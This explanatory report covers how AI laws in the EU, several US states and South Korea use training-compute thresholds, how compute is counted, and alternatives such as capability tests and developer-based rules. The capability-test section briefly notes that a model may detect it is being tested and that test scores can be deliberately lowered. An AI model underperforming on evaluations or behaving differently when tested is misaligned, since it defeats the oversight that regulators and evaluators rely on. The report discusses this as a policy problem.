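The AI Act places its duties on providers, meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but the definition includes no compute threshold. According to the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into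 images or video.

The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can qualify. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A year after the guidelines were published, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^23 FLOP.

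The Commission based this threshold on eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A raw FLOP count ignores how compute is split between parameters and data. One of the eight models has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which puts it below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22. If both had used the same recipe, the larger model's compute-optimal equivalent would be about 14 times the smaller one's under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. That ratio is very uncertain because the smaller model trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, but the threshold probably covers the weaker of the two models and not the stronger.

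The Act itself sets the second threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, did not change this threshold.

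Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the duties that follow. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset. Data quality doesn't change the FLOP count, so it can affect a model's legal status in the EU only through a case-by-case decision.

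### Which operations count

The guidelines count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters count. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider must count cumulative compute, which includes pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. The guidelines generalize this to all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

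| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the provider starts from or merges into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
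| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating part of the forward pass to save memory | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |

If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning suggests that discarded attempts in reinforcement learning count too, although the guidelines don't say so explicitly.

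The earlier example was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B. Under these rules, its cumulative compute is 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP if the text is private and 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP if the text is public. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama doesn't count in either case. Only the 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP used to update the small model's parameters counts toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold, so the model is below that threshold even if the text is private.

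Providers may estimate compute from chip usage, from the model's architecture or in any other way, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions. Every operation counts equally whatever its number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the count.

Checking these estimates is a separate problem. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research centre, examines how hard it is to verify training runs, both declared and undeclared.

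### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate chips well before a large run, so under the guidelines, they should estimate cumulative compute before pretraining starts. A provider should notify the Commission at that point if its estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise, it should keep monitoring its compute, because later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model and adds to its total.

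In the notification, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it arrived at the estimate. The provider can also argue that the model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and useful evidence includes actual or forecast benchmark scores, the model's architecture and how the provider selected its data. The provider can't base this argument on safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model that needs them still poses the risk.

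The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A model slightly above the threshold therefore has a better case for exemption once competing models are far more capable.

The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and end when it tells the provider that it accepts. If it rejects the argument, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and can fine the provider.

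### Models that another company modifies

Many companies further train models made by others. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute, so a fixed number of FLOP would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size.

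The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

A company that doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's compute instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original posed systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it didn't.

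The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as a high threshold that spares most companies that fine-tune models, and according to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach it. But the rule measures how much compute a company added, which is a poor guide to how much it changed the model. Modifications that use much less compute can matter, such as the fine-tuning for tool use that Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed.

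### The US states and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is less clear than in the EU whether the compute used to generate such data counts. It also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

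Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information with each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They also send the Office regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

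New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and largely follows California's definitions. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also set a threshold for how much a developer had spent on compute, but the final law replaced it with one for revenue. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

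Under the revenue tests, the developers of two models trained with the same amount of compute can have different legal duties. The tests spare young companies the cost of compliance, but a company's revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous its model is.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute. Safety duties apply if a model reaches this threshold, uses the most advanced technology and is capable of a broad and serious impact on people's lives, safety or rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

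### Who sees the information

In the EU, providers report the FLOP count to the regulator, not to the public. Annex XI of the AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the compute used (for example, as a number of FLOP), the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If the provider doesn't know the energy consumption, it can estimate it from the compute, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The provider gives the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. National authorities can obtain it through the AI Office.

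Downstream firms, which build products on the model, receive a different set of documents. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, these must at least include the architecture and the number of parameters, but not the compute or the number of training tokens. A firm that wants to apply the one-third rule may therefore lack the number it needs. Since July 2026, downstream firms that think a provider has broken the rules have been able to complain through a European Commission channel (2026).

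The disclosures about data are divided in a similar way:

| Information | Public | Regulator | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, training time and energy consumption | No | On request | No |
| Architecture and number of parameters | No | On request | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated it | Only through the summary below | On request, with the number of data points and how the provider selected them | Yes |
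| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification of a model above 10^25 FLOP | No, but the Commission must publish a list of such models | Yes | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | Yes | No |

According to Pinsent Masons, the public summary has to follow a Commission template that requires providers to list the websites that supplied the most data. It is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The summary can show where a provider got its text, but not how much compute that text saved.

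Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the summary and follow a copyright policy. A developer can therefore release an open model below 10^25 FLOP on the EU market without telling anyone how much compute was used to train it.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to publish a FLOP count or describe their training data. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether they used synthetic data. AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so it also covers small models.

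### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and another 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data that it keeps private.

| Line | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 | Parameter updates | 9.5 × 10^24 | Crossed |
| EU, 10^25 | Cumulative compute | 1.1 × 10^25 | Crossed |
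| US states and South Korea, 10^26 | At most, everything | 1.1 × 10^25 | Not crossed |

Without the compute used to generate the synthetic data, the model's total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the EU's presumption of systemic risk wouldn't apply. That compute also wouldn't count if the synthetic text were publicly accessible. As the guidelines are worded, the company might therefore avoid the presumption by releasing the text, although this wouldn't change the model's capabilities.

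The true total could also be below the 10^25 threshold, since an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 with a 30% margin covers totals from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. The company still has to notify because its best estimate is above the threshold. If it planned all the stages from the start, it should notify before pretraining begins. If it decided on the later stages only after releasing the base model, it has two weeks from when it knows the total will pass the threshold.

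The company must prepare the technical and downstream documentation, publish the data summary and adopt a copyright policy. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Releasing the weights under an open licence wouldn't exempt it from any of this. Its best option is to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, which is plausible when the training compute is only 10% above the threshold. If it ignores its duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has no duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or the South Korean compute rule, however large its revenue.

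The result changes if a second company does the later work. Because the base model took less than 10^25 FLOP, the guidelines, read literally, count only the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP that updated parameters. That is 19% of the base model's compute, less than the third (2.7 × 10^24 FLOP) that would make the second company a provider. Neither company would have to notify the Commission, although the finished model took the same 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

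If the second company had instead spent all 3 × 10^24 FLOP on training, the modification would have used 37.5% as much compute as the original model, making the company a provider. The modified model's cumulative total would include the compute used to train the original, so it would apparently also cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The guidelines don't cover this case directly, because their rules on systemic risk in modified models are written for cases where the original model already posed that risk.

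If the second company couldn't find out or estimate the base model's compute, its threshold would be a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22. That is one-eightieth of the threshold for a company that knows the figure, so even the smaller modification would make the second company a provider.

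## How thresholds respond when training becomes more efficient

A legal threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, but the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance fall every year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train can be matched three years later by one trained with about 3.7 × 10^23. A threshold between those numbers covers only the first model, even though both can do the same things.

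| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 × 10^24 | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10^22 | 1 year |

Even the rate in the last row may be too slow for this purpose. The relevant rate is that of catch-up, which MIRI put at 16- to 60-fold a year.

Separately from efficiency gains, growing budgets push developers past fixed thresholds. A developer whose largest run grows fivefold a year, starting from 10^24 FLOP, passes 10^25 after 1.4 years and 10^26 after 2.9. If the leaders' runs grow at the same rate, the developer is as far behind them as before, but it now has the duties of a frontier company.

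The two effects call for opposite corrections. After three years, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^23 to keep covering the same capability. To keep covering only the leading models, it would have to raise the threshold to about 1.25 × 10^27, more than 3,000 times the lowered figure. The right correction depends on whether the law is meant to address a fixed level of danger or the newest models.

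In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown make a case for focusing on the leading developers. Better efficiency lets more developers reach a given capability, but it also lets those with the most compute go further. The largest developers will therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. This argument holds only if the preparations are effective. If nobody finds a defence against a model that helps people make weapons, the danger grows as more companies become able to train such a model.

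### How many models are above the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the effect of growing budgets. Kumar and Manning estimated the total compute that would be available for AI, then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). They also expected the number of models above any fixed threshold to grow faster every year.

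Unlike a fixed threshold, one set relative to the largest training run would capture roughly the same number of models each year over the forecast. The median forecast is about 7 models a year within a factor of three of the largest run, about 15 within a factor of ten, and 21 or 22 within a factor of thirty, although the intervals around these medians are wide.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, written after Illinois adopted its law in July 2026, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP. It cites a projection that about 30 models will do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

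Forecasts like these may be too high. Kumar and Manning assume that training runs will keep growing in proportion to developers' stock of chips, but OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Anthropic has since disclosed how little compute it needed for its own models.

### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan's post on pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure on X at almost the same time. The disclosure covers models that advanced the frontier of capability as well as small, cheap ones.

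Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to account for most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not slow its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it.

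Anthropic gave no figures for individual models to support its claim that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs, and the claim makes its engineers look good. But the company is using it to argue for stricter rules on itself. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than it affects most competitors, because he believes Anthropic's training is more efficient, although he can't see their figures.

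Despite the disclosure, Anthropic may still be covered by the laws set at 10^26. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold. One such model is enough, even if the developer has not released it. Anthropic's statement is about most of its released models, so others may exceed the threshold. SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so if Anthropic's figures leave any of that out, the legal totals are higher.

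SB 53's reporting duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving their other models but doesn't require it. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in January and a more capable one with 6 × 10^25 in September. It must publish a report on the older, weaker model but not on the newer one. If it had never trained the first model, it would have no duties under SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws. According to IT之家's account of McCandlish's post, relying on the 10^26 threshold alone has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

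Efficiency gains are less of a problem for the EU's 10^25 threshold for now. McCandlish's remark that a threshold of 10^25 would cover more Claude models implies that some fall between it and the higher threshold in the three American states. The Commission can also designate a capable model below the EU threshold. The state definitions include the compute threshold, so a model below it isn't covered, however capable it is.

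Anthropic's proposal would delay the problem. If training efficiency triples each year, lowering the threshold tenfold adds about two years before the compute needed for a given capability falls below it, or one year if efficiency improves tenfold annually. Limiting the change to large developers would keep the number of regulated companies small, but small companies that catch up later would still not be covered.

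### Powers to adjust the lines

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, without new legislation, but Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026.

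The article allows the threshold to be raised or lowered. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it if the aim is to keep covering models with the same capability. But the state of the art also includes larger training runs, which are a reason to raise it.

The Commission can designate a single unusually efficient model under Annex XIII without changing the threshold. The Annex's criteria include data quality, benchmark results and the number of business users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The weakness is that the Commission has to find the model first, since compute below the threshold triggers no notification. No designation on these grounds appears to have become public by early December 2026.

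Other thresholds are easier to change. The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which the Commission can revise itself, and South Korea's threshold is in a government decree.

California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria favour a raw FLOP count over a measure that corrects for efficiency. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has not yet changed the 10^26 threshold.

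New laws take effect slowly compared with how fast the technology improves. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. A threshold chosen in January 2027 to exactly match some dangerous capability would be about three times too high when the law took effect.

### Effective-compute triggers

A more ambitious solution is to replace the fixed compute threshold with a different kind of trigger. The main candidates differ in how well outsiders can measure them, how developers could avoid them, and how early it is clear whether they have been met.

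| Trigger | Measurable from outside? | Easiest way to avoid it | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Roughly, from chips and time | Train more efficiently | Before training |
| Effective compute | Hardly | Choose a favourable reference recipe | Before training, as an estimate |
| Distance from the largest run | Only if the leaders disclose their compute | Stay far enough below a rival's oversized run | After the rival discloses |
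| Capability tests | Yes, with access to the model | Underperform on the test | After training |
| Size of the developer | Yes, from company accounts | Move the work to another company | Before training |

AI companies have tried using effective compute in their safety policies to decide when to test models. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. OpenAI's early policy used a factor of two, and Google DeepMind's used a factor of six. Anthropic's second version, from October 2024, called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The third version, from February 2026, replaced this system with risk reports every three to six months.

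Testing on a fixed schedule may give much the same result as testing each time effective compute quadruples, as the old rule required. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it quadruples about every six months. At 50-fold a year it takes about four months, and at 7.5-fold about eight. A company that tests every three to six months will usually test at least as often as under the old rule, without calculating a multiplier.

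That calculation is the main obstacle to using effective compute in law. Suppose a developer doubles its raw compute, and its researchers think the new recipe is between 1.5 and 3 times as efficient as the old one. Effective compute has then grown between three- and sixfold, so it may or may not have crossed a fourfold trigger. A cautious company can run the tests anyway, but a regulator that wants to impose a fine has to prove that the model crossed the trigger, and might have to retrain the old recipe at several sizes to do so. The result would still depend on the test text, as it did in Magic's comparison with open models.

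A multiplier based on pretraining would also miss the gains from reinforcement learning, just as a limit on loss would.

Legislators could write an assumed rate of efficiency improvement into the law instead of measuring it. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 that fell threefold every year would reach 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029, and developers could plan for it. But the assumed rate could be wrong. If efficiency actually improved 1.5-fold a year, the 2029 threshold would be 8 times too low and would cover many models unnecessarily. If it improved tenfold a year, the threshold would be 37 times too high.

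### Lines relative to the frontier

The United States briefly had a threshold that could change as the technology advanced. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, because withholding a capability that anyone can download achieves little. The department withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, so the adjustable threshold was never tried.

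Officials would have needed a way to compare the power of two models to apply the rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, took a little under 10^25 FLOP to train. Its release would have changed nothing if officials had compared models by compute, since the threshold was already ten times higher, but it could have exempted closed models that used far more compute if they had compared capabilities. The rationale also suits export controls better than safety duties, because a dangerous capability doesn't become safe when it is widely available.

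A threshold set at a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute would keep the number of covered models manageable, as Kumar and Manning's forecast shows. But estimates of the largest runs of 2025 range from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run could be anywhere from about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

The threshold could also rise because of an inefficient run. If one company used 10^27 FLOP with a mediocre recipe, the threshold would rise to 10^26 FLOP and exempt most of the Claude models of 2026, including some of that year's most capable models. Developers planning a run also can't know what their rivals will disclose before that run finishes. Comparing capability instead of compute would solve the problem of inefficient runs, but developers still couldn't predict their rivals' disclosures. The Commission already compares capability when a provider contests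 its classification under the AI Act.

### Capability tests

McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, in addition to the size of training runs. Capability tests have the advantage of measuring an ability whether it came from compute, data or reinforcement learning.

Tests of a new model come late, which is why Kaplan supports a waiting period before companies use the model for research. The results also depend on how much effort the testers put in, what tools they give the model and whether it detects that it is being tested, so a developer who wants a low score has many ways to get one.

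Good tests therefore need outsiders with a great deal of access, which raises the question of who sees their findings. Anthropic said it redacted details from METR's October assessment because they could help competitors, though METR was free to disclose that its findings depended on the redacted details. Under recommendations that California published in November 2026, evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings, according to Wiblin.

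Evaluators also depend on the companies for future work. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state's expert panel suggests that officials could assign the evaluations instead of letting companies hire their own auditors.

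At the federal level, President Trump's recent executive order on voluntary testing sets no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers, according to Mondaq. The director can respond quickly to an efficient model, but developers can't work out in advance whether their models will be included, and outsiders can't check whether officials are applying the same standard to everyone.

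### Duties based on the developer

If the same company trains many models, a law can regulate the company instead of applying a threshold to each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research as a possible trigger. A company can't escape such a rule by training more efficiently if it spends the savings on more research. The rule would miss a small company that copies a dangerous capability cheaply, so it would regulate few companies besides the leaders.

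The revenue tests in state law don't yet work this way, because they apply only to companies that have also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for state standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Wiblin describes the same standards as applying to every large frontier company. The difference matters because the 10^26 threshold will still determine who is covered if the eventual bill borrows SB 53's definition of a frontier developer.

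The plan would also require companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This would shift the limits from the size of one run to total research compute, which Kaplan says still matters. But capping the share wouldn't cap the amount of automated research. A company limited to 10% could double that research by doubling its chips, and models that need less compute to run would let it run more AI researchers on the same chips.

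Companies could also relabel their work, and Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research in a way that prevents this. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt such a definition. They want restricting the compute it covers to slow progress even if companies redescribe their work, and they want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on. The simplest option is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety work, narrow product development and outside access, but would drop the exemptions for safety work and product development if these proved too hard to police. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

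None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to follow through. But when he welcomed the report, he named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, and did not mention the cap.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. New models often outperform older ones many times their size, for reasons that training FLOP doesn't measure. Scaling laws predict loss far better than they predict particular abilities, so nobody can say how many FLOP a model needs before a given danger appears. She expected fixed thresholds to fail, and recommended thresholds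 that change with each year's models, combined with other measures in an index of risk.

Heim and Koessler, writing the same summer, accepted many of these limitations but defended using compute as a first filter, after which evaluations would determine what precautions the developer must take. They also expected regulators to revise the threshold over time.

Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for. If it is a first filter, false alarms are acceptable because an evaluation will clear a harmless model, but many misses are not, because nobody may examine a model below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms, which is worthwhile as long as evaluations are cheap and evaluators are available. Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading company in depth.

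Hooker's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the American state laws, where the compute threshold alone determines whether a model is covered. The EU's system is closer to what Heim and Koessler had in mind, because it treats the threshold as a presumption that developers can contest and also lets the Commission designate models below it.

Later developments have mostly strengthened Hooker's side. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that governments had built their rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason while answering. No change to a training threshold can fully correct for that, because the same finished model becomes more capable when given more compute per answer. Anthropic's disclosure is even stronger evidence. Some of the most capable models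 in the world are below the 10^26 threshold three years after President Biden's executive order introduced it.

Compute may still be a useful filter. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while vastly more models were in use. If the leading Claude models of 2026 are mostly between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 would still distinguish them from nearly all other models.

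Catch-up, where later developers reach the same capability with less compute, is harder to deal with. A capability that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take between 8 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 a year later at MIRI's rates, well below even the lower threshold. A compute threshold can alert a regulator to the first company that reaches a dangerous capability, but probably not to those that catch up later.
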